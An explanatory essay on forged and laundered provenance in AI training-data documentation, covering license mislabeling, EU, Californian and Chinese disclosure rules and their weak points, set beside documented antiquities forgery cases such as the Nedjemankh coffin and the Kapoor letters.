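# Forged and Laundered Provenance in the Documentation of AI Training Data

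## What a provenance record is and how it can be false

AI models learn from training data, which is text, images, audio and code that a developer gathers, mostly from other people's work. Whether the developer may use a given batch depends on where it came from and on what terms its makers released it. This is rarely clear from the data itself, because text looks the same whether its writers gave it away or a pirate site copied it. Developers, their customers and regulators therefore rely on documents.

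Those documents are often wrong, sometimes through carelessness and sometimes because the data passed through several hands before reaching the buyer. People can also write false ones on purpose. The antiquities trade has had the same problem for decades. A vase from last year's illegal dig can look exactly like one that left its country lawfully a century ago, so which museums will accept it depends on its papers. Prosecutors and scholars have analyzed many such papers in detail, which makes the trade a useful comparison for data.

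### Provenance of objects and of datasets

Provenance is the history of where a thing came from and whose hands it passed through. The International Observatory on Illicit Traffic in Cultural Goods' page *Due diligence / Good faith* defines a museum object's provenance as its history from discovery or creation to the present day. *PROV-Overview* (2013), published by the web standards body W3C, defines provenance more broadly as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing "a piece of data or thing", which others can use to judge how much to trust it.

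In everyday usage, "provenance" can mean either the history of an object or dataset or the documents that describe that history. The two need separate names because only the documents can be false. Here, provenance means the history, and a provenance record is any document or metadata that states it, such as a letter from a former owner, an export license, a dataset's description page, or a signed log.

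A dataset usually has a more complicated history than an antique vase, because it comes from many sources, such as encyclopedia articles, forum posts, scanned books, or text that another AI model generated. Someone selects and cleans material from these sources, and may pay people to annotate it. Someone else then bundles the resulting dataset with others. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced 44 popular collections for finetuning (the later stage of training, which adapts a general model to particular tasks) and found 1,858 separate datasets inside them. One collection held 450. Each person who repackages the material can attach new terms to it, and after a few rounds the record of the original sources is often lost.

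Someone then uploads the bundle to a hosting platform, most often Hugging Face, where people share datasets and models. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards*, the uploader writes a plain text file, which the site displays as the dataset's main page, or "card". A few lines of metadata at the top of the file give the language, size and license. A developer downloads the dataset, trains a model on it, and uploads the model with its own card and license. A programmer elsewhere builds the model into an application.

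AI training data passes through a supply chain, in which "upstream" means nearer the sources and "downstream" means nearer the finished application. A dataset's lineage is the full set of its upstream sources. The chain can widen quickly. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the small text model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 21 listed training datasets and is used by 1,656 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone who builds one of those applications relies on the documentation of all 21 datasets and on their upstream sources.

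### Licenses, and the labels that stand for them

Copyright automatically gives the maker of a creative work exclusive rights to it. A license is permission that the maker grants in advance, usually with conditions, which lawyers call obligations. Four families of licenses cover most of what matters for datasets.

Permissive licenses, such as MIT, Apache-2.0 and the Creative Commons license CC BY, allow nearly any use, including commercial use, as long as the reuser keeps the credits and notices. Share-alike licenses also require anyone who adapts the material to release the result under the same or compatible terms. CC BY-SA, which covers the questions and answers on Stack Exchange, is the usual example, and "copyleft" software licenses such as the GPL work similarly. Non-commercial licenses forbid uses aimed primarily at commercial advantage or payment. These conditions can be combined,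 and Creative Commons' *Sharing Openly, Sharing Globally* lists six combinations.

The fourth family is no declared license, which newcomers often mistake for permission. Choose License's *No License*, a guide for programmers, explains that unlicensed work stays under exclusive copyright, so nobody else can copy, distribute or modify it without legal risk. Specialists disagree about how much this should worry developers. Mahari and colleagues argue that a dataset with no license imposes no conditions, so developers can often treat it as commercially usable, depending on their country and how much risk they will accept. *Don't Trust the Label* counts the same datasets as "all rights reserved". The default rule of copyright supports the stricter reading. The looser one depends on an exception, such as fair use in the United States, which courts apply case by case. Exceptions may well cover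 a lot of training, and Creative Commons concedes that much AI use falls outside what its licenses can govern, but a developer who relies on an exception is no longer relying on the provenance record.

A hosting page shows the license as a short tag, like "mit" or "cc-by-sa-4.0", that points to the full text. Creative Commons' *Legal Code Defined* separates three layers in each of its licenses: the full legal text, a plain-language summary and a machine-readable version. Only the full text has legal force. Permissive software licenses require every redistributor to pass on the license text and the copyright notice, and a repository that contains only the tag gives its users neither. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, argue that reuse without the text may fall outside the license, and they found the text missing from 96.5 percent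 of the permissively labeled datasets they checked. Their argument may overstate the danger in the ordinary case, since an owner who types "mit" presumably means to permit reuse. A tag from someone who had no right to license the data is a much worse defect, and it looks identical to the owner's tag on the page.

A label can also be accurate and still mislead. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) gives the example of large web collections such as Dolma and FineWeb, which their publishers released under an open license called ODC-By. That license covers each collection as a compilation but not the individual documents, whose authors keep their copyright. A developer who sees the label could wrongly conclude that the documents are openly licensed too.

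### Missing, mistaken, laundered, forged

ImageNet-1K, a standard set of images for training computer vision systems, declares no license, and a careful reader can at least see that the license is missing.

A provenance record can be false by mistake. Mahari and colleagues compared the licenses listed on hosting sites with those the dataset creators had chosen, and found that the listed licenses were often more permissive. As far as they could tell, this happened because research teams publish code and data together with a license for the code, and volunteers who later list the dataset apply that license to the data.

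Laundering means passing a thing through steps or hands that make its tainted or unknown origin look clean. For example, the dataset Books3 contained 196,640 books from the pirate library Bibliotik and circulated under an MIT label, though the rights holders had not granted permission. In the antiquities trade, "laundering" implies that someone does this knowingly. Researchers who audit datasets use the word for the effect, whether or not anyone intended it. Kandpal and colleagues apply it to redistribution under an incorrect license, typically by someone who does not hold the rights. Jewitt and colleagues, in *Don't Trust the Label*, include any step that removes or replaces a work's original terms.

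By that definition, one ordinary upload is enough to turn a missing record into a laundered one, even if nobody lies. Facebook released the vision model convnext-base-224, which was trained on ImageNet-1K, under Apache-2.0. A user who looks only at the model sees a settled license, although the dataset had none. Similarly, the language model with 21 training datasets is labeled simply Apache-2.0, though nine of those datasets declare no license and three carry share-alike terms.

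Forgery means making a false record, or altering a true one, in order to deceive. For example, a dealer might buy a recently looted vase and use an old typewriter to write a letter, dated 1962, in which a dead relative describes the vase on the mantelpiece. Similarly, a data seller might scrape a pirate library and then write a dataset card that lists only public-domain books, perhaps attaching fabricated consent from a publisher.

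Checks that catch honest errors can fail against forgery. If a record mistakenly lists the code's license as the data's, a buyer can find the mistake by opening the original research repository. A forger expects this check and prepares the repository to support the false record.

### Who depends on the record

Developers depend most directly on a provenance record because they have to decide whether to use the data before training. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) reports that methods for "unlearning" data often fail to remove the information fully or damage the model in other ways. A developer who learns after training that the record was false may therefore have to choose between retraining and legal exposure, which can be large. The AI company Anthropic settled one lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion.

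When a provenance record is false, rights holders lose the terms they set for their work and, often, the evidence that it was used. Longpre and colleagues write that artists and writers want compensation, control and credit, all of which require knowing that the work went into a model. An infringement claim also depends on whether the defendant had access to the work. If the record lists another source, the author may never learn that they have a claim.

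Regulators have begun to require developers to publish descriptions of their training data. An official who reads a summary compiled from false cards learns very little about the data.

Companies that buy a model or build on one are furthest from the data's sources and least able to check them. They still risk a takedown, a forced change of license or a damages claim, even though they only trusted the label that came with the model.

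### How much a document proves

Each of these people faces the same small problem in probability. Call a dataset clean if its real history permits the use its record allows, and tainted if it does not. Before looking at any document, a buyer has some rough odds that the dataset is clean. The document should change those odds according to this rule, a form of Bayes' theorem:

$$\frac{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{document})}{P(\text{tainted} \mid \text{document})} = \frac{P(\text{clean})}{P(\text{tainted})} \times \frac{P(\text{document} \mid \text{clean})}{P(\text{document} \mid \text{tainted})}$$

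After seeing the document, the odds that the dataset is clean equal the odds before seeing it times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the chance that a clean dataset would come with such a document, divided by the chance that a tainted one would.

In an invented example, a developer is considering 100 datasets, of which 80 are clean and 20 are tainted, so the odds that any one is clean are 4 to 1. A letter from the original publisher confirming the terms comes with 72 of the clean datasets (90 percent) and 6 of the tainted ones (30 percent), whose launderers managed to get one. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so the odds that a dataset with a letter is clean are 12 to 1, which matches the count of 72 clean to 6 tainted. A letter therefore lowers the risk that a dataset is tainted from 20 percent to about 8 percent.

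If the letters become so easy to obtain that 18 of the 20 tainted datasets have one too, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. The 72 letters for clean datasets are still true, but a buyer learns nothing from them. A document that a launderer can get as easily as an honest owner can proves nothing, however official it looks. The license tag on a hosting page is close to this, since anyone can type one in a few seconds.

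The ratio can even fall below 1. CINOA's *SHOULD DUE DILIGENCE RESEARCH PROVIDE A COMPLETE HISTORICAL RECORD?*, from an international federation of art dealers, maintains that research on older works rarely turns up a complete history and that a gap should not by itself raise suspicion. Dealers profit when buyers tolerate gaps, so the source is not neutral, but its claim is partly right. If most honest owners have lost their papers, an object without papers is not much more likely to be tainted than any other. A full file can even be evidence against an object. Suppose 30 percent of clean objects come with a full file, while 60 percent of tainted ones do because forgers make files to order. A full file then halves the odds that the object is clean.

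Several documents strengthen a case only to the extent that they are independent. Two letters that each have a likelihood ratio of 3 have a combined ratio of 9 if they come from unconnected people, but if one forger typed both, the second adds almost nothing.

### The 1970 standard

The antiquities trade shows what happens when buyers start paying for a particular kind of document. On 17 November 1970 UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, adopted a convention against the illicit trade in cultural property, but it had little effect on buyers at first. Smarthistory's *Provenance and the Antiquities Market* credits the later change in the trade to prosecutions in New York and Rome in the early 2000s, which persuaded dealers and curators that they could be punished.

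Museums then adopted the convention's date as their test. Under the North American Association of Art Museum Directors' *Guidelines on the Acquisition of Archaeological Material and Ancient Art* (2013), a museum normally should not acquire an ancient object unless research shows that it was outside its probable country of modern discovery before 1970, or left that country legally afterwards. One exception allows a museum to make an "informed judgment" about a work with an incomplete history if it then explains its reasoning on a public registry.

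The 1970 cutoff that museums use for antiquities is a professional norm with no general legal force. Anonymous Swiss Collector's *Profoundly Ethical*, a critical essay on museum practice, attacks the "myth" that an antiquity is fine to buy if it was abroad before 1970. Italy and Greece have had laws against the theft of their antiquities since the nineteenth century, so a vase smuggled out of Italy in 1950 passes the museum test even though it left illegally.

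The directors' association adopted the 1970 test in 2008, replacing a rule that let museums buy objects with at least ten years of provenance. A smuggler could satisfy the old rule by leaving a vase in a warehouse for a decade. Waiting does not help an object meet a fixed date, but documents from the right years do. Smarthistory, drawing on auction data that Silvia Beltrametti and James Marrone published in 2016, reports that classical objects that meet the 1970 threshold sell for higher prices. Some of that premium may reflect quality, since fine pieces tend to have longer collecting histories. Even so, of two similar vases, the one with a letter from 1965 will usually sell for more. The owner of the other therefore has a reason to want such a letter, though one written now and dated 1965 would be false.

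## What the documentation rules require and who checks them

The law in the European Union and California requires AI developers to publish a summary of what they trained on, whereas museums adopted the 1970 test voluntarily. Chinese developers prepare more paperwork, mainly for the regulator. Dataset creators can also use voluntary documentation formats. The rules differ greatly in how specific a statement must be, but none requires an inspector to trace the data to its source.

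### The EU's public summary

The EU AI Act has rules for "general-purpose" models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, which can do many tasks. A company that puts such a model on the European market must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form, which covers every stage of training. The company must post the summary on its website and wherever it distributes the model by launch day. Developers who give their models away must publish one too.

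The Commission wanted to protect trade secrets, so the required detail depends on where the data came from.

| Where the data came from | What the company must state |
|---|---|
| Public datasets, free to download | Name and link for each "large" one (over 3 percent of all the public data used in that medium); a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders or their representatives | Whether there is any, and in which medium (text, images and so on) |
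| Private datasets from anyone else, such as data brokers | Names only if they are already publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Web pages the company scraped | Names and behavior of its crawlers (the programs that collect pages), dates, kinds of site, and the top 10 percent of domains by amount scraped; small companies may list fewer |
| Users of the company's products | Which products, and in which medium |
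| Output of other AI models | Names of any general-purpose models on the market; some information about others |
| Anything else, such as books the company scanned | A description in prose |

Companies give the total size of their training data only in broad bands and don't have to reveal the mix. For text, the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the training data of two models in that band could differ in size by a factor of 10,000.

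The 3 percent threshold lets developers use large datasets without naming them. If a developer trains on a trillion tokens of public text datasets, the threshold is 30 billion tokens. The pirated collection Books3 comes to about 20 billion tokens if a book averages 100,000, so the developer could leave it unnamed and mention "fiction and non-fiction, some under copyright" among the other public data.

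The form also requires the least detail about the sources through which laundered data is most likely to enter. A company that buys data through a broker can describe it in general terms without naming anyone. For licensed data, it ticks a box and states the medium. The Commission reasons that rights holders are parties to the license and so already know about it. This reasoning holds only if whoever signed held the rights. If a seller used forged consent to license someone else's books, the real publisher is not a party to the license, and nothing in the summary could alert it.

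A company that trained on a large, mislabeled public dataset can also fill in the form truthfully, and its link will lead to a page that lists the wrong license.

### Enforcement in Europe

The Commission's AI Office supervises these summaries. It may verify that a company has filled in the form correctly, but under the notice it will not go through individual works or check whether a company used specific content. The Commission can fine a company that does not comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 101 of the Act, the same maximum fine applies to a company that answers a formal request with incorrect or misleading information.

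The duty to publish began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to document older ones, but the AI Office could not enforce anything until 2 August 2026. Just before that date, the EU amended the Act. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the changes as the first formal amendments since the Act's adoption. They postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* confirms that the duties on general-purpose models and the AI Office's powers stayed on schedule.

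The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office also asked more than 30 companies that week how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission had singled out developers that had not published the form or had ignored informal questions. A company that does not reply gets a second request and then risks a fine.

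Mätzler also mentions a new complaint tool and a tool for whistleblowers. The whistleblower tool may prove more useful against false summaries, because an engineer who loaded a dataset can tell when a summary omits it and an outside reader can't.

Compliance was poor at first. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, assessed the five summaries they could find early in the year. Four passed, including those from Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative, but OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. The researchers suspected these companies of exploiting the year without enforcement. Maynard, in *EU AI Act training transparency*, suggests instead that they were mostly relying on the 2027 deadline for older models. That deadline does not apply to models released since August 2025.

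Once enforcement began, the large companies did publish summaries. In AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), researchers at Trinity College Dublin graded nearly all the summaries available in early August, mostly giving a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. They found no provider that had listed the websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. The lab's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, with another 46 models that appear to need one and lack it. The Swiss model Apertus has an A and an A+, while the graded summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all fall between C+ and D+.

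These grades measure how fully and clearly a company filled in the form. The lab has no access to the training data, so a false summary would score very well if it were complete and clear.

### California's AB 2013 and the xAI case

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. It covers systems released to Californians since January 2022, including free ones, and applies to developers of any size. The summary must cover twelve topics, which *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (a range is enough), and the dates of collection. Developers must also state whether they bought or licensed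 the data, whether any of it is under copyright, and whether it contains personal information.

Nobody has to approve a summary before it is published, and the statute has no penalty of its own. A state assembly committee identified California's Unfair Competition Law as the likely means of enforcement, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court can order a company to change its conduct and impose civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Courts decide what counts as one violation, so a false summary could cost a company almost nothing or quite a lot.

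Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law days before it took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that the complaint called training datasets trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI argues that the law is unconstitutional because it compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, is too vague to follow, and takes property without compensation by making companies reveal their secrets. The state replies that a summary is a factual product disclosure that helps people compare AI systems, and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish.

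On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which US law protects less than other speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that Bernal did not rule that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. As of 28 November the court had not ruled, and developers still had to publish the summaries.

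California's best defense of the law is its lawyers' argument that the burden is modest because the law requires only high-level descriptions. If the state wins on that ground, developers will have good reason to think they don't have to provide anything more detailed.

### How much a reader can test

According to Popular AI's summary, OpenAI's California disclosure groups the company's data into public material, data from partnerships, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data (AI-generated text or images). xAI's disclosure also names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. Google described the data behind its Gemini 3 Pro model in similar terms. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes a passage in which Google mentions data from users, AI-generated data, and datasets that it "acquires or generates in the course of its business operations".

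It is hard to imagine a fact about the training data that would make any of these statements false. A developer that had trained on Books3 could publish the same list, since pirated files are also on the public internet. Maynard similarly observes that every company that has filed the EU form ticked the box for public datasets. Because they all gave the same answer, it doesn't help a reader tell their training data apart.

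Orr (2026) notes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that copyright holders cannot tell from OpenAI's disclosure whether their work is in the data, and that copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to disclose little. The AI Accountability Lab found in August that none of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training appeared in the EU summaries.

Slightly more specific statements would make some checks possible. Most companies that filed an EU summary named Common Crawl, a free archive of the web published in dated editions, but did not say which edition they used. If they did, a blogger could check whether that edition contains a particular page, and if they named their crawlers, a site owner could search the server's logs for visits. Precise claims are also easier to doubt than vague ones. In one copyright case, Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues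 from a 17-year period, and the judge called it "rather fanciful" that Meta had used no others, according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

Even so, these tests mostly confirm that something on the list is real and do little to reveal what a developer left out. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that academics promoted data disclosures as "nutrition facts" for AI. Food labels work partly because anyone can have a laboratory measure the sugar in a cereal bar, but outsiders have much weaker ways of finding out what went into a model.

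### Asking for information that nobody has

AB 412, a bill that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in California in 2025, would require developers to document the copyrighted works they know they used. A copyright owner could ask whether a particular work was among them.

Critics object that nobody has this information. There is no complete register of who owns what, and a scraped web page rarely comes with reliable details of its owner. *California's AB 2013* (Goodwin, 2025) makes the same point against the milder law, arguing that some sources lack clear provenance or license information and that developers who build on other people's datasets or models may be unable in practice to verify the licenses.

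This is right about ownership. A developer with billions of web pages cannot say who holds the rights to each one. But it can say which files it used for training if it kept a log, and a request under AB 412 mostly depends on that. The owner supplies the work and proof of the rights, so the developer only has to search for that work and does not need to know who owns everything else. The search is harder for excerpts and translations, which will not match the original exactly.

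Blankvoort and colleagues add that small research teams have completed the EU form, so well-funded companies should be able to. This is good evidence that a team that plans for the form can complete it, but weaker evidence that a company that scraped the web for years without keeping records could do so. Some of the teams with top grades, such as the French company Pleias, also chose openly licensed or public-domain text from the start.

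EU rules make some allowance for missing records. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if the developer of a model from before August 2025 cannot recover some information despite its best efforts, it must state and justify the gap. For public datasets, the form also accepts "not known" as an answer about when the data was collected. A rule that accepted only complete histories would reward people who invent them, much as the price premium on vases with old papers does. The risk is that companies will routinely answer "not known" to avoid looking for the information.

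For websites too small to appear on a company's list, the Commission recommends that companies tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain. This voluntary measure is a weak version of AB 412.

### China's source files and samples

Chinese rules require evidence for each source. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies to use data from lawful sources and to explain the source, size and type of their training data when the authorities ask. A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, explains how to apply these requirements in practice, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in November 2025.

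Under the 2024 document, a company that uses an open dataset must have the dataset's license. A company that collects data itself must keep records of the collection and may not take material that a site's owner has prohibited others from collecting. A company that buys data needs a binding contract, the seller's commitments about the data's origin and quality, and material supporting those commitments. Without these it should not use the data. The European form requires much less, since a company can buy from an unnamed broker and describe the purchase in a sentence.

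The public does not see these files. A company that wants to launch a public chatbot does a security assessment itself or hires an outside assessor, and submits the report when it registers with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Companies that break the rules face warnings, orders to fix the problem and suspension of the service, as well as fines under China's data and cybersecurity laws.

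The 2024 document also calls for sampling, which neither the EU nor California requires. Reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 percent must pass. Software then screens at least 10 percent of the whole, with a required pass rate of 98 percent. The reviewers check for 31 security risks, most of them kinds of unlawful or harmful content, such as incitement against the state or discrimination. The list also includes infringement of intellectual property, which is much harder to spot because a reviewer cannot tell from a paragraph of a novel whether the seller had permission to sell it. The company still has to rely on the seller's papers for that.

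### Voluntary formats and their free-text fields

In 2018 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components. A datasheet is a long list of questions about why the creators made the dataset, how they collected it, whether the people in it consented, and whether third parties have restricted its use. The creators answer in prose. Gebru and her colleagues designed the datasheet mainly to make creators think about their choices and to inform users, not to catch false answers. The dataset cards on Hugging Face cover some of the same ground more briefly.

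Newer formats make dataset documentation readable by software. Croissant, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, has fields for a dataset's creator, license and download address, plus a checksum for each file. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, so it changes if the file is altered. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has published provenance standards with fields for a dataset's source, lineage, legal rights and intended use.

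Software can check some of this documentation. It can confirm that the checksum matches the file, the link works, the file is as large as the card claims, and the license field names a real license. The checksum is useful because it shows that a buyer has the same files as the person who wrote the description. But someone who assembles a dataset from a pirate library can also compute a valid checksum for it.

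Software cannot check the fields that matter most for provenance. These include where the material came from, how the creators collected it, whether people consented, and whether whoever chose the license had the right to do so. Someone types this information into a datasheet, a card or a Croissant file, and the hosting site publishes it as written. Unless the writer has also signed a contract, a false entry usually carries no penalty beyond the removal of the dataset if someone notices.

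## Forged papers: inventing an origin

Hosting sites publish dataset descriptions as written, so anyone can invent an origin for a dataset by typing it into the description. Inventing one for a looted statue takes more work, because museums and auction houses expect old papers and have some idea of what they look like. Prosecutors have seized dealers' emails and files that show in detail how forgers do it.

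### The parts of a false history

A forger starts with the date, because the invented sale or export has to come before whichever cutoff matters to the buyer. Egypt severely restricted antiquities exports in 1983, India passed its main antiquities law in 1972, and many museums now use 1970 as their cutoff. Forgers often pick a date only slightly earlier than the cutoff, perhaps because every extra decade needs another owner. *The End of the Beginning*, a post on the looted-antiquities blog Chasing Aphrodite, argues that such convenient dates should be a red flag to curators.

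An invented origin is harder to check when the buyer cannot contact the named past owner. Paul Barford, a critic of the antiquities trade, told The National (2025) that naming a dead relative also gets a seller around Egypt's more recent export rules. Some named owners may never have existed. OCCRP's *The Ancient Egyptian Treasures of a German Sailor* (2025) traces a series of antiquities to the "collection" of Johannes Behrens, supposedly a naval officer from Bremen who bought them in the early twentieth century. Pieces with his name reached the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, the Louvre Abu Dhabi and Christie's. A Swiss billionaire who paid nearly €1 million for one of them later said he could find no evidence that Behrens had existed.

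In 2022 Andrew Crowley offered Sotheby's three stone figures in the style of the Bronze Age Cyclades, with forged invoices recording their purchase by his grandfather in 1976. Sotheby's specialists doubted both the figures and the invoices, and called the police. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Fraudster sentenced after investigation by Met's Art and Antiques Unit*, detectives found the American designer of the invoices' typeface, which was not in use until 2001. Someone had also drawn the dealer's logo with a pen or an artist's tool to make it look embossed. Crowley pleaded guilty to fraud and received a suspended sentence in May 2026.

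Finally, a good forger ties the story to something real. The papers for several Behrens pieces have him buying from Habib Tawadros, a real Cairo antiquities dealer who advertised in a tourist guide in the 1950s. A buyer who looks up Tawadros will find him, and may take this as support for the story. But a forger could find Tawadros in the same guide, so his existence doesn't help show whether the papers are genuine. The details that would matter are harder to confirm. A source in the French investigation told OCCRP that investigators found no sign of Tawadros dealing in the 1930s, when Behrens supposedly bought from him.

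### The coffin of Nedjemankh

In or around October 2011, looters in Egypt's Minya region took a gilded coffin, about 2,000 years old, containing the mummy of a priest named Nedjemankh. They cut it open along the seams, threw the mummy away and photographed the dirty coffin on a blanket with a Nokia phone. The pictures soon reached Roben Dib, a dealer who worked with Serop Simonian of Hamburg. The Manhattan District Attorney's Office (2019) described what happened next in a letter to Egypt's antiquities minister.

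Smugglers took the coffin to Dubai in 2012. In February 2013 Dib wrote the text of an invoice, and a trader in Sharjah copied it onto company letterhead and signed it. It described a "Greek-Roman sarcophagus" made of gypsum and worth €5,000, and the courier's form gave the country of manufacture as Turkey. Unlike an Egyptian coffin, which could only have come from Egypt, a Greco-Roman one could have come from many modern countries. A restorer in Germany cleaned it up, and by 2015 it was in Paris. In May 2016 the dealer Christophe Kunicki and his partner offered it to the Met for €4.5 million.

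They supplied a scan of an Egyptian export license, number 1145, dated 11 May 1971. According to the license, Simonian's brother Simon had acquired the coffin from the heirs of Tawadros and sold it to a buyer in Switzerland. The date falls before the strict law of 1983, as Sitavanc, Ferland and Renold (2019) point out in *Nedjemankh and His Gilded Coffin*, and six months after the UNESCO convention. Under the museum directors' guidelines, an object that left its country after 1970 must have left legally, which an export license could show.

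The forgery was not very good. The stamp read "A.R. Egypt", for Arab Republic of Egypt, but the country was still called the United Arab Republic in May 1971 and took the new name that September. The license also carried two dates, 1961, made by handwriting a "1" after a printed "196", and 1971, in red ink higher up. The German translation that the dealers supplied gave only 1961 and the French one gave both years, so prosecutors concluded that someone had added 1971 after the German translation was made and before the French one. The signature line for the head of the antiquities authority was blank.

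The Met checked the license, but in a way that could hardly have exposed the forgery. In December 2016 a curator asked Egyptian officials to confirm it. The officials asked to see it, and she replied that she had only its number and date, although the dealers had sent the museum a scan three months earlier. The officials did not answer. The Met asked the dealers for the original, but they said the owner had lost it and sent a letter from Simon Simonian instead. The notary's certificate that came with the letter was dated eight months after it. The certificate was on a separate sheet, and the box for describing the notarized document was empty, so it could have come from any other document.

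The museum also received a certificate from the Art Loss Register, which keeps a database of stolen art, stating that nobody had reported the coffin missing. Only the looters and their customers knew it had been dug up, so nobody else could have reported it. By then the museum's file listed three different current owners: the Swiss buyer, Serop Simonian, and a "Mr. D." who had supposedly owned the coffin since 1984. The dealers had also given two accounts of whose dealer number was on the license.

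In June 2017, a few weeks before the final agreement, Egypt's repatriation department asked for a copy of the license. A curator asked Kunicki which version to send, and sent the one with the exporter's name blacked out. The exporter was Simon Simonian, whose dealer license Egypt had canceled in June 1971. Prosecutors believe that without his name the officials had no reason to object. The Met paid €3.5 million, about $4 million, in July.

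The coffin was the centerpiece of an exhibition that drew 448,096 visitors. The exhibition closed in February 2019 because prosecutors had seized the looters' photographs while investigating Dib and Simonian. The files were dated October and November 2011, and an email with the pictures attached had come from an Egyptian internet address.

Kunicki's lawyer then sent the Met photographs supposedly taken during a restoration in Germany and "date stamped in 2005-2006". They were cropped scans of the looters' own pictures, without the one that showed the coffin lying on gravel. The looters' phone, a Nokia N73, did not go on sale until August 2006.

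No trial has tested the prosecutors' account, and a man who answered the phone at Kunicki's office in 2019 insisted that the documents were correct. But the errors on the license are visible in the scan, and the Metropolitan Museum of Art (2019) accepted that it had received a forged license and a false ownership history. Kunicki now faces charges of gang fraud in Paris. Noce (2026), in *Alleged antiquities smuggler's children convicted of money laundering in Germany*, describes the French case against Serop Simonian, who denies trafficking, as stalled.

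In August 2026, a Hamburg court convicted two of Simonian's children over sales to the Louvre Abu Dhabi and ordered the confiscation of €32 million. They have appealed. ARCAblog's *Keeping It in the Family* (2026) reports that prosecutors in that case alleged another forged Egyptian export permit, for a princess's set of coffins.

The ring seems to have reused its paperwork. Prosecutors found a blank 1970s invoice from an Egyptian exporter, which Dib apparently filled in for multiple objects. French police found seven fake certificates for a stone slab naming Tutankhamun, and Artnet News reports that they were identical to certificates for other pieces that Kunicki and Dib had sold. An investigator comparing many files would soon notice this repetition, which a museum cannot see from a single file.

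### Letters from accomplices and from the dead

Subhash Kapoor ran the Manhattan gallery Art of the Past, and an Indian court later convicted him over idols stolen from a temple. Around the end of 2005, thieves broke into a different temple in Tamil Nadu and stole eight figures, including a bronze of the god Ganesh, for a fee of about $12,000. By May 2006 the Toledo Museum of Art in Ohio had bought the Ganesh for $245,000.

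The museum had a letter dated 2 January 2006, in which Selina Mohamed wrote that her mother had bought the bronze on a trip to India in 1971, the year before the Indian law. The letter was on the letterhead of Kapoor's own gallery. Toledo's curator spoke directly to the supposed previous owner, as a careful buyer might, but this was Mohamed, who was Kapoor's girlfriend. An accomplice is even more useful to a forger than a dead owner, because an accomplice can confirm the false story when a buyer checks it.

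Prosecutors alleged that Mohamed had been helping to fabricate ownership histories since 1992. The Hindu's *Many museums accepted false provenance certificates produced by Kapoor* reports that there were many dozens of letters, and that museums accepted them without checking. The letters helped to sell pieces to museums in Singapore, Florida and Australia. Mohamed pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor conspiracy charge and received a conditional discharge in 2015, a sentence without prison.

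Another complaint in 2019 charged Kapoor with 86 counts. According to The Art Newspaper, the complaint says Kapoor routinely made false purchase invoices with an old typewriter and old letterhead from various companies. The evidence attached to the complaint includes certificates and letters on antique paper. The complaint also alleges that in 2011 Kapoor showed a government informant a giant looted Buddha head in a storage unit and offered to help create a provenance for it.

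According to *Antiquities Dealers Arrested For Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, Erdal Dere, the owner of the Manhattan gallery Fortuna Fine Arts, and his associate Faisal Khan named real collectors who had died as the past owners of pieces that Khan had recently acquired, mostly in Asia. Dere also fabricated documents to match, and the charges against him included aggravated identity theft. A suspicious buyer can look up a dead collector's name and find that the person really did own antiquities, which is an advantage over a name like Behrens.

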